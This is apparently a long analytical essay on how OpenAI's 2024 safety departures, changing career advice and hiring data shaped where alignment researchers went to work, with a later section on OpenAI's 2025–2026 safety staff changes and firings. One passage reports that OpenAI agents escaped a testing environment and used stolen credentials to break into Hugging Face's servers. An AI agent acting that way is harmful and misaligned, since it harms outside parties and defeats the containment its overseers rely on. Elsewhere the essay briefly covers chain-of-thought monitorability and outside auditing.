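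He conceded that a safety researcher at DeepMind would spend more time on internal politics and bureaucracy. This worried him less because he doubted that most of a researcher's impact came from the research. His critics disputed this point. One thought research productivity probably did matter most, and guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more compute per researcher. The same critic added that even if influence mattered most, a newcomer would find DeepMind harder to influence than Anthropic because it was so large and bureaucratic.

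Another critic, who signed as Ray and was probably Arnold, thought neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a good enough safety culture. Anthropic seemed to him close enough to fix, while DeepMind was "too intractably far gone", and he wanted at least one good lab to exist. He cited OpenAI, where he felt events had thoroughly confirmed his pessimism. If his view was typical, OpenAI's conduct had also made people trust DeepMind somewhat less.

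Some commenters defended DeepMind. One thought most people overestimated Anthropic's lead on safety, and said DeepMind had thought more about international coordination, including its chief executive's support for a joint research body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. But the commenter also noted that Google had the final say at DeepMind. Two people who appeared to work on DeepMind's safety teams invited readers to join them.

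Another reply connected the choice to how safety works at a lab. In an O-ring process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one failed part ruins the whole. A Swiss-cheese process has several layers of protection, each with holes, and harm gets through only if it passes all of them. Hypothetical figures show how much the difference matters.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
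|---|---|---|
| **O-ring:** ten steps must all go right | Nine steps are 95% reliable and one is 70% | All ten steps are 70% reliable |
| Chance of a good outcome before the newcomer | 44% | 2.8% |
| After the newcomer raises one 70% step to 95% | 60% | 3.8% |
| **Swiss cheese:** each layer stops half of all harm | Five layers | Two layers |
| Harm that gets through before the newcomer | 3.1% | 25% |
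| After the newcomer adds a layer | 1.6% | 12.5% |

In the O-ring case, the newcomer adds about 16 percentage points at the careful lab but only one at the careless lab, where nine other weak steps remain. In the Swiss-cheese case, the newcomer adds about 1.6 points at the careful lab and 12.5 at the careless one. Arnold's view of OpenAI resembles the O-ring case. Barnes's defence of the listings makes more sense if safety works like Swiss cheese. Security work plausibly does, since a second barrier can prevent a disaster after a password is stolen.

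Xu mentioned OpenAI only in a list of labs, but his reasoning applies to it. After August 2024 OpenAI still had some of the best models in the world and had lost almost half of its long-term safety researchers. Going by numbers alone, one more safety researcher should have mattered more there than almost anywhere else. But this wouldn't hold if the company would not use the researchers it had, and the Superalignment team had struggled to get chips. A researcher considering OpenAI in order to make a difference needed some reason to think that this had changed.

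The candidate may also count the benefit of helping a responsible lab stay ahead of its rivals. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that this argument "can't be true for all labs at once". After May 2024, the argument was easier to make for Anthropic than for OpenAI, but employees of any lab can persuade themselves of it.

Xu thought the choice between labs probably mattered less than whether to work at a frontier lab at all, because the public might hold a lab job against someone after a future AI disaster. One commenter replied that some people had left OpenAI for respected jobs in government or at nonprofits, such as Paul Christiano, who later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Xu said he was worried about how the public would see them later and did not think people on safety teams were tainted yet.

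Zvi Mowshowitz gave more weight to the work a job involved. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was very reasonable to do legitimate safety work at a lab the candidate had evaluated. He objected to people joining OpenAI or DeepMind to build a career or improve the company's outlook on safety while their daily work made the models more powerful. He thought the 80,000 Hours guidelines were "very wrong" on this point.

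### Candidates' own reasons

The advice shows what advisers thought, but candidates may have ignored it. People who left OpenAI with doubts about it, such as Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders, explained their decisions most fully in 2024. They decided before 80,000 Hours changed its advice, so the new advice cannot have prompted them. 80,000 Hours cited the departures of Leike's team as a reason for changing its view.

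The employees who left OpenAI are an imperfect guide to how job candidates saw the company. They had inside information, and some had already earned enough to quit. A new graduate with only one offer from a frontier lab was in a weaker position and might have accepted it despite sharing all their doubts. People who turn down an offer also have little reason to announce it, and those who accepted one from OpenAI that summer had some reason to keep their misgivings quiet.

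In late May 2024 the journalist Lazzaro called Anthropic the "main beneficiary" of researchers' concern about safety, and suggested that engineers might avoid reckless companies for fear of being blamed if something went wrong. Both ideas are plausible, but she described only the moves of Leike and Anthropic's founders, who were established figures at OpenAI when they left. She did not show that candidates who didn't already work at OpenAI were choosing differently.

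### The advice in 2026

By September 2026 the wording of the guide's comparison of the companies had barely changed since August 2024. 80,000 Hours had added one concern about OpenAI, its legal struggle in 2024 and 2025 to end the nonprofit's direct control and "pursue shareholder value with fewer constraints". The guide still listed no specific concerns about Anthropic. It also still reported that AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second "at the time of this writing", although that passage was two years old. The footnote on Karnofsky used his old foundation's new name, Coefficient Giving, but omitted his 2025 move to Anthropic.

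The job board had changed much more. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours warned on the card for its OpenAI listings that it had concerns about OpenAI's record on safety and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It was confident only in safety and security jobs, of which it listed 30, and suggested that anyone with an offer from OpenAI contact its advisers. It kept the listings because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important. Arnold had asked for the listings to be removed and they were not, but the warning was now close to the kind he and Habryka had wanted.

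80,000 Hours also included warnings on the card for its Anthropic listings. In what appears to be a later version, from November 2026, it wrote that the frontier companies were speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and called this "gambling with our future". It told readers to take a safety job at such a company only if they had a confident case for the job's impact and had tested that case on others. It listed 38 Anthropic jobs, again only in safety, policy and security.

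In March 2026, nearly two years after the departures, 80,000 Hours objected to OpenAI's own record. Its later objection to Anthropic was to what every frontier company was trying to build, so a candidate could not avoid it by choosing a different one. The two cards may date from different months, and because the text on Anthropic's is about frontier companies in general, 80,000 Hours may since have put the same words on OpenAI's.

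## What hiring data show about the causes of the move to Anthropic

Employment records cover thousands of engineers and researchers, including those who never publicly explained their choices. They list employers and dates but not reasons, so the evidence about causes has to come from comparisons. The most useful comparison is with Google DeepMind, which also lost staff to Anthropic but had no similar public crisis over safety.

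### SignalFire's 2025 figures

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies and uses a database of more than 650 million careers to help them recruit. In May 2025 it reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. At the end of their second year, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

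SignalFire does not list Anthropic or OpenAI among its notable investments, though it gains publicity for its database from a striking result. It credited Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible work, clear career paths and the popularity of its Claude models, and did not mention AI safety. The safety explanation came from Nolan (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Anthropic's commitment to safety "appears to have also attracted some top engineers" and gave Leike as an example. Her article includes no reply from any of the three companies.

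The retention figures come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. For example, two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 had not changed their profiles, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025).

Job titles are another difficulty. *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), a later SignalFire report, defines engineers as people with standard titles such as software engineer or machine learning engineer, and excludes people with ambiguous ones. AI labs often call their researchers "members of technical staff". If SignalFire used the same definition in May, it may have missed many of the alignment researchers.

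SignalFire said its retention analysis covered 2023 and 2024. It did not say what period its data on moves between companies covered, so nobody can split the 8 to 1 ratio into moves before and after May 2024.

OpenAI's weaker retention cannot be purely a result of the events of May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The retention figures cover people who, according to Jackson, joined between 2021 and early 2023, so their two-year marks fell between 2023 and early 2025. Anyone who joined OpenAI before mid-May 2022 had already passed that mark when Sutskever and Leike resigned, and others in the group had left by then. OpenAI's retention was also slightly better than Meta's, so OpenAI looks fairly ordinary for a large technology company, and Anthropic and DeepMind look unusually good at keeping people.

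### Counts, rates and small numbers

SignalFire did not publish the number of moves behind its ratios or say whether it had adjusted the ratios for company size. "Eight times more likely" sounds like a comparison of rates, but writers often use it to compare counts.

The transfer ratio can differ greatly depending on whether it compares counts or rates. If 80 of OpenAI's 2,000 staff left for Anthropic and 10 of Anthropic's 500 staff left for OpenAI, the ratio of counts would be 8 to 1. But the rates would be 4% and 2%, so an OpenAI employee would be only twice as likely to switch as an Anthropic employee.

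The correct adjustment would also have changed during the period, because OpenAI was growing fast. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, quoting Business Insider, reports that the company grew from around 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 4,000.

Ratios like these can change a lot when few people move in one direction. If 22 engineers went from DeepMind to Anthropic and two went the other way, the ratio would be 11 to 1. One more move to DeepMind would cut it to about 7 to 1, below OpenAI's 8 to 1. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether the difference between the two companies' ratios is meaningful.

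### The comparison with DeepMind

SignalFire found a slightly higher transfer ratio for DeepMind than for OpenAI, although DeepMind had no similar safety crisis. This is the best evidence in the data that Anthropic's appeal explains much of the flow of engineers. It suggests that Anthropic would have recruited heavily from OpenAI even without the events of 2024.

Company size weakens this inference. If SignalFire compared counts, DeepMind's ratio may be higher just because more people worked there. Adjusting for size means dividing each ratio by the other company's size relative to Anthropic's, so OpenAI's ratio would be the higher one if DeepMind had more than about 1.4 times as many engineers as OpenAI (11 divided by 8). SignalFire expected some of the movement because DeepMind's "larger, tenured team is ripe for movement".

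According to Nolan's 2025 article, DeepMind reportedly used noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months while it continued to pay them. These clauses should have reduced moves to Anthropic, which makes the ratio of nearly 11 to 1 more impressive. They may also have inflated DeepMind's measured retention, since someone on paid leave can still list DeepMind as their employer.

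People also had reasons to leave DeepMind that had nothing to do with Anthropic. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former staff described low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind later tightened its rules on publishing research, with a six-month embargo on some papers. That change became public in April 2025, too late to explain most of the moves SignalFire could have seen, but the turn towards products had started earlier.

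DeepMind's staff also had reasons to leave, though different ones, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if researchers had no such reasons. Like Leike at OpenAI, they objected to the priority given to products, but they were mostly describing the loss of open-ended science and did not accuse their managers of neglecting catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's conduct may also have affected the DeepMind figure. A DeepMind researcher who wanted to join a younger company in the summer of 2024 could choose OpenAI or Anthropic, among others. If she chose Anthropic because of the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, she would appear in the data as a gain from DeepMind, even though she had chosen it because of OpenAI's conduct.

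### Newer figures from Zeki Data

SignalFire's ratios are now old, and its June 2026 report gives neither transfer ratios nor retention for individual labs (SignalFire, 2026). The best newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that shared its analysis with Fortune in August 2026. DeepMind did not respond when Nolan asked about the findings.

Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies from public information. Its data suit the question better than SignalFire's because they cover research scientists and members of technical staff and leave out managers and non-technical employees, but they do not separate out alignment researchers.

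| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| Engineers moving to Anthropic for each one moving the other way (SignalFire, 2025) | n/a | 8 | Nearly 11 |
| Arrivals for each departure (Zeki, in Nolan) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki, in Nolan) | 152% | 97% | 27% |
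| Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there, year to August 2026 (Zeki, in Nolan) | 25% | 14% | n/a |

The last row of the table avoids one of the problems with SignalFire's ratios. Everyone in it left DeepMind, so differences in the size of the old employer cannot distort the comparison. The row also excludes people who were escaping from OpenAI. People leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic nearly twice as often as to OpenAI, which may reflect Anthropic's appeal, OpenAI's damaged reputation or the number of jobs each company had to fill. Another 21% went to Meta, which had no reputation for caution about catastrophic risk, so many of those leaving DeepMind must have cared more about other things.

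Anthropic's 22 arrivals for each departure also help show how much of the imbalance in transfers growth alone can produce. Suppose OpenAI hires 570 people in a year and loses 100, while Anthropic hires 550 and loses 25. These numbers are invented but match Zeki's ratios. Suppose also that everyone who leaves either company picks at random from 10,000 vacancies across the industry. On average, 5.5 people will move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 1.4 will move the other way. The transfer ratio is 3.9 to 1, although nobody prefers either company.

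The 8 to 1 ratio is about twice that baseline. The comparison is rough, because Zeki's ratios are for 2025 and SignalFire's data are mostly older. It also takes the number of departures as given, though some people may have left OpenAI because of its conduct. The calculation is of little use for DeepMind, because its arrivals per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Depending on the date, random choice would produce a transfer ratio between 1.8 to 1 and 11 to 1.

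If each company grew at Zeki's annual rate for it and had its 2025 ratio of arrivals to departures, departures over a year would equal very roughly 7% of Anthropic's initial research and engineering staff and 21% of OpenAI's. Faster hiring therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the companies' ratios, and people also left OpenAI at a higher rate. But they had many places to go besides Anthropic. Nolan, citing Reuters, reported that Mira Murati had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her startup in February 2025.

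### What the MATS data add about alignment researchers

Alignment researchers are such a small part of these companies that they could behave quite differently from other engineers without changing the totals much. In the invented example of 80 moves to Anthropic and 10 back, removing the five people from OpenAI's safety staff known to have joined Anthropic after leaving in 2024 lowers the ratio only from 8 to 7.5. Even if OpenAI's conduct caused all five moves, it would have had little effect on the transfer ratio.

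MATS trains alignment researchers, most of whom are early in their careers and have never worked at OpenAI. Before a career fair in early 2024, 23 of its scholars named the organisations they most wanted to meet, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The three most popular were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The scholars' interest in different kinds of employer was similar to that of the previous summer's group, apart from government institutes that had not existed then.

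Anthropic was therefore already attractive to alignment-minded candidates before May 2024. OpenAI was too, only a few months after the board crisis, which fits the career advice of the time. However, the survey is small, and scholars were asked whom to invite to a fair rather than whose offer they would accept. Their research subject also mattered, since about 44% of the group worked on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, and all three companies had teams in that field.

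A similar survey from early 2025 could show whether OpenAI lost its place, but the later data from MATS can't, because MATS surveyed 123 former participants in the third quarter of 2025 without splitting their answers by company. Its figures for employment at frontier labs are also hard to believe. MATS reports that all 18 respondents from one recent cohort worked at a frontier lab and that 94% of the same group worked at an AI safety organisation, but it doesn't say how the categories overlap. It also warns that responding was voluntary and that successful former participants were more likely to answer.

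There is some evidence of what these candidates wanted before the departures, but no comparable measurement from afterwards. The argument that OpenAI's conduct changed their choices therefore has to rely on individual accounts and the change in career advice.

### Equity and pay

Money could explain many of the moves, even if concern for safety played no part. In July 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public and was valued at nearly $1 trillion (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for the chance to own shares in a company before it went public.

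But they mentioned shares in OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so equity explains leaving Google better than it explains choosing Anthropic over OpenAI. Anthropic's shares may have seemed to have more room to grow because it was the smaller company in 2024, but someone joining that summer could not have counted on its 2026 valuation.

OpenAI could also compete on pay. According to Nolan's 2025 article, some of its top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop people from joining Sutskever's new company. If the highest offer had decided every move, OpenAI should have kept more of its people.

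Dario Amodei gave a different explanation on a podcast in 2025. He refused to match Meta's largest offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to other employees, and said Meta was trying to "buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in the mission. Jackson reported that several of his staff had turned Meta down. This is some evidence that they cared about more than immediate pay. It is weaker evidence that they cared about more than money in general, because they already held Anthropic shares that they could expect to rise in value.

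### Successful products

SignalFire thought that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use, and that Claude's popularity with programmers might give Anthropic an edge in hiring. This is plausible for engineers, and it may matter to alignment researchers too, since they need strong models to study.

Product success doesn't explain the early moves to Anthropic well. OpenAI had the leading models in 2023, so this should have drawn people to OpenAI instead. Anthropic released Opus 4, which it called "the world's best coding model", in 2025, after the period that SignalFire's retention analysis covered.

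Product success is a better explanation for moves to Anthropic in 2026. A column in the Chinese outlet DoNews, *硅谷AI大逃杀* (2026), put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in August 2026, up from $9 billion a few months earlier, and OpenAI's at $40 billion. The column is a weak source for exact figures, but Anthropic's commercial success could attract candidates in 2026 in a way it could not in early 2024.

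### Colleagues and mentors

People often follow former colleagues to a new employer. Nolan reported that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and that two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. No scandal prompted these moves. Leike's reunion with Burns and Kirchner at Anthropic looks similar, except that Leike had left OpenAI in protest.

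A mentor can play the same part for new researchers, and this route to Anthropic was open before OpenAI's troubles. Nina Panickssery, for example, worked under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in the summer 2023 MATS programme, published a paper on steering language models, and then joined Anthropic, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In MATS's survey of former participants, 24 people credited the programme with useful professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor.

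DeepMind could also meet potential recruits through mentoring. In the winter of 2023–24, Neel Nanda of DeepMind trained 39 people in interpretability through MATS. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that scholars who stayed on in London that spring visited DeepMind's offices to meet its safety researchers and pitch projects. Mentoring can explain why a particular scholar chose Anthropic, but it should have helped DeepMind recruit as well.

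It is also hard to tell whether mentors change where people go. The post *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have found such a job anyway and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. The first condition is relevant here because MATS applicants choose which mentors to apply to, so someone who already hopes to work at Anthropic may seek out an Anthropic mentor. The job would then result from that earlier preference.

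### The number of safety jobs

The available counts do not show that Anthropic had more jobs for alignment researchers, which could also have attracted them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies. According to the summary *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, around 200 of them at OpenAI. That leaves about 170 at the other three companies combined.

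The estimated 200 safety staff at OpenAI must include many people outside long-term alignment, since Kokotajlo had counted about 16 people still working on AGI safety there in August 2024. According to the summary, the estimate does not define "safety", so it may combine alignment research with policy work and the prevention of everyday misuse. The estimate is also for 2026, when OpenAI had had almost two years to rebuild. Still, the estimate makes it harder to argue that people chose Anthropic because OpenAI had no safety jobs.

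*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and that its hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment. A company that hires fewer beginners has to recruit more people from other employers, including its closest rivals. This can also increase the flow from OpenAI to Anthropic, even if candidates' opinions of both companies stay the same. New graduates who prefer Anthropic may be missing from the data because the company had no job for them.

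In 2024 a shortage of managers may have limited Anthropic's hiring more than a shortage of applicants. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a MATS post from that May, that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire and that a lack of them would probably hold back its growth. If alignment research had the same shortage, Leike's arrival eased it by giving Anthropic an experienced manager who could build a team, just as OpenAI was dividing its own team among other groups. Some of the jobs that then drew people to Anthropic may have existed because Leike had fallen out with OpenAI.

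## OpenAI's standing with safety researchers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI could have won back alignment researchers if they had avoided it only because of what they learned in May 2024. It had already dropped the non-disparagement clause and had the money to hire new teams and fund their experiments. By 2026 it employed a large safety staff, and one of the field's most influential researchers had joined its board. But it had also lost more of its safety leaders, and in October 2026 three researchers it had just fired accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

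### New teams and new recruits

OpenAI kept hiring for safety after it closed the Superalignment team. 80,000 Hours listed 30 safety and security jobs there in March 2026, and Olson roughly estimated its safety staff at 200. These figures suggest that the company could pay for safety work and fill the posts, but they are weak evidence that researchers trusted it, since people may join a company despite serious doubts about it.

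Two of the later recruits were Tomek Korbak, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In July 2025, while still at those organizations, they led a widely read paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to preserve people's ability to follow a model's written reasoning. Both then went to OpenAI, more than a year after the news about the compute pledge and the exit agreements. Their research subject may explain the move, since the companies that train frontier models decide whether anyone can read those models' reasoning. Their hiring is good evidence that serious alignment researchers were still willing to join OpenAI after the events of 2024. OpenAI fired both in the autumn of 2026.

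OpenAI had also changed who oversaw its safety decisions in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee and Altman left it. By April 2025, only two of the committee's five original staff members, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Two others, Schulman and Weng, had left the company.

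The most prominent newcomer was Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee in September 2026. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce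 the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He was encouraged by how seriously the board and the company's leaders took the problem.

Christiano's reasoning resembles Mark Xu's argument for going where one more careful person would matter most. It does not easily apply to a job candidate, because a director on that committee can vote on a release, whereas a new researcher has to ask a manager for chips. Christiano's decision is some evidence that a well-informed former employee thought OpenAI's leaders could still be persuaded, but he did not say that alignment researchers should work there.

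### The Mission Alignment team and the merger of safety with research

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team early in 2026 and moved its seven members to other groups. Altman had announced Joshua Achiam as the team's leader on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. After the closure, Achiam became "chief futurist". The column's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but OpenAI confirmed the basic facts, calling the change a "routine reorganization" of the kind that happens at fast-moving companies.

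That explanation comes from Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, a hostile blog post that treats the closure as a repeat of May 2024. According to the post, OpenAI forms a safety team with credible researchers, cites it as proof of its commitment, then dissolves it when there is pressure to release products.

The two teams had less in common than this account implies. Superalignment was a technical research group with more than three times as many people and a public promise of compute. According to the blog, the Mission Alignment team also had a technical task, making models follow human intent in difficult settings, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. If Platformer is right, the closure eliminated few jobs for alignment researchers. It was a greater loss to anyone who had been reassured that OpenAI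 was paying some staff to focus on its mission. Achiam left in July, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026).

The change that July affected many more people. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, was leaving. His work covered both alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a replacement. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the change as the latest in a long line of safety exits and closed teams.

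The merger is consistent with OpenAI's position in 2024, when it described the end of the Superalignment team as a deeper integration of alignment into research. That argument has some merit. The Superalignment team had been separate and had struggled to get chips, and a single executive responsible for both research and safety has more reason to care whether the safety work gets done. But she also has to settle disputes between the two, and if she favours research, no safety leader of equal rank can object. How well this works depends largely on Glaese's priorities and on how Chen judges her performance, and a candidate can't learn either from an organisation chart.

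Leike, Schulman, Weng and Heidecke had each led a major part of OpenAI's safety work, and all four left within 26 months. Their reasons differed, and Schulman and Weng expressed no complaint about safety. Even so, a researcher who joined OpenAI to work under a particular leader could not expect that person to stay long.

### Weng's return

Weng, a former vice president for research and safety at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later cofounded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati. In July and August 2026, she was reportedly returning to OpenAI. She had never publicly said that she had lost confidence in the company, so her return would not necessarily show renewed confidence.

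Others had already returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines. In January 2026 three senior executives abruptly left the startup and OpenAI quickly hired them, with at least two more employees expected to follow, according to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*. Barret Zoph, a researcher who returned, had left OpenAI on the same day as Murati. Trouble at the startup could explain Weng's return at least as well as a change in OpenAI's treatment of safety. The return of someone who had left in protest, such as Leike or Kokotajlo, would be stronger evidence that OpenAI's standing with safety researchers had recovered, but neither has gone back.

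### The firing of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Reports give different dates for the firings because OpenAI defended them twice. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on Thursday 1 October 2026. The same day, OpenAI told CBS News that three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered on X on Friday 9 October. This reply prompted the Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had called him to a meeting "last week", so the company probably fired the three between 28 September and 1 October.

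The background was an accident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment. To get information they needed for a task, they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

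Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang said the company gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes". Her account appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting.

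Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow what the models are doing and why. According to the letter, board members and executives supported him, and he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

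The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, including the one Christiano had joined a month earlier. They denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They called the Hugging Face investigation "without precedent" and wrote that OpenAI's internal policies "were being developed in real time". Korbak had believed he was following those policies. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

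OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust" and a pattern of misconduct, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It did not identify the information or say which policies the researchers had broken. A research leader praised the three researchers' work in an internal memo and denied any retaliation. OpenAI agreed with the letter's main recommendations, which were to embed outside safety auditors in the company, keep frontier models monitorable and protect open discussion of safety. It said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors.

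OpenAI's statements are not fully consistent. The company told Fortune of several violations but did not link the firings to its dealings with METR. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of the case. This is consistent with what Korbak says OpenAI told him. It doesn't settle whether Korbak broke a rule, because a contact person can be authorised to talk to an auditor and still share information he shouldn't.

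Achiam, who had recently left the company, took a position between the two sides. He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought OpenAI had published too little, because no one could judge whether such a serious and possibly damaging step was justified without knowing what kind of information was involved.

The researchers' best evidence of retaliation is the timing. All three had posted on X in September to call for slower development or raise safety concerns, and two had worked on an embarrassing investigation. But staff at several labs were speaking out that month. An outsider would need to know how many outspoken employees OpenAI did not fire, and whether it had dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar breaches, to judge how suspicious the timing is.

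It was also the second disputed dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff that year. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

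A candidate had reason to worry about the October firings even if OpenAI had followed its own rules. Many safety jobs now involve outside evaluators, so employees must decide what to share with them. If the rules were still being written during the investigation, an honest researcher could have broken one without knowing it. Because a misunderstanding about disclosure could get them fired, a candidate for a similar role would want to know in advance who approves disclosures to an auditor, and to have each approval in writing. In 2024 the comparable precaution was to ask how many chips a team would get, though a shortage would only have prevented an experiment.

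The three criticised the company publicly and in detail within about ten days of leaving. Anyone who had signed OpenAI's old exit agreement would have breached it by doing the same. It isn't clear what, if anything, OpenAI asked them to sign, but this was an improvement on its past, because candidates in October 2026 could hear both sides of a dispute that they might never have learned about in 2023.

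### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the first news of the firings, David Robinson announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and the writing of the company's safety reports for 12 major launches. According to ifanr, he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the three firings.

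Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He thought this guaranteed occasional failures and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, citing the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that frontier companies should instead work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. In three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of making planes fly safely or running reactors. These passages appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

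Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company made sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and paused training or held models back when necessary. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week because it failed the company's own safety tests. Altman and Brockman had said in May 2024 that it would be fine if safety standards delayed a release, and here the company kept its word at some commercial cost.

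The shelved launch only partly answers Robinson, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during testing. Holding a model back from the public would not have stopped them. Pusateri said OpenAI was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, monitoring models earlier in training and working more with outside evaluators. These changes address that failure, but making them after a break-in is an example of the trial and error that Robinson criticised.

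Robinson's criticism differs from most of what people said when they left in 2024. Kokotajlo and Saunders had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and Markov accused Altman of lying. Robinson accused nobody of bad faith and called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care. His criticism is closest to that of Leike, who had complained that safety culture came second to products. Robinson must have joined around the spring of 2023, and he stayed for more than two years after Leike left.

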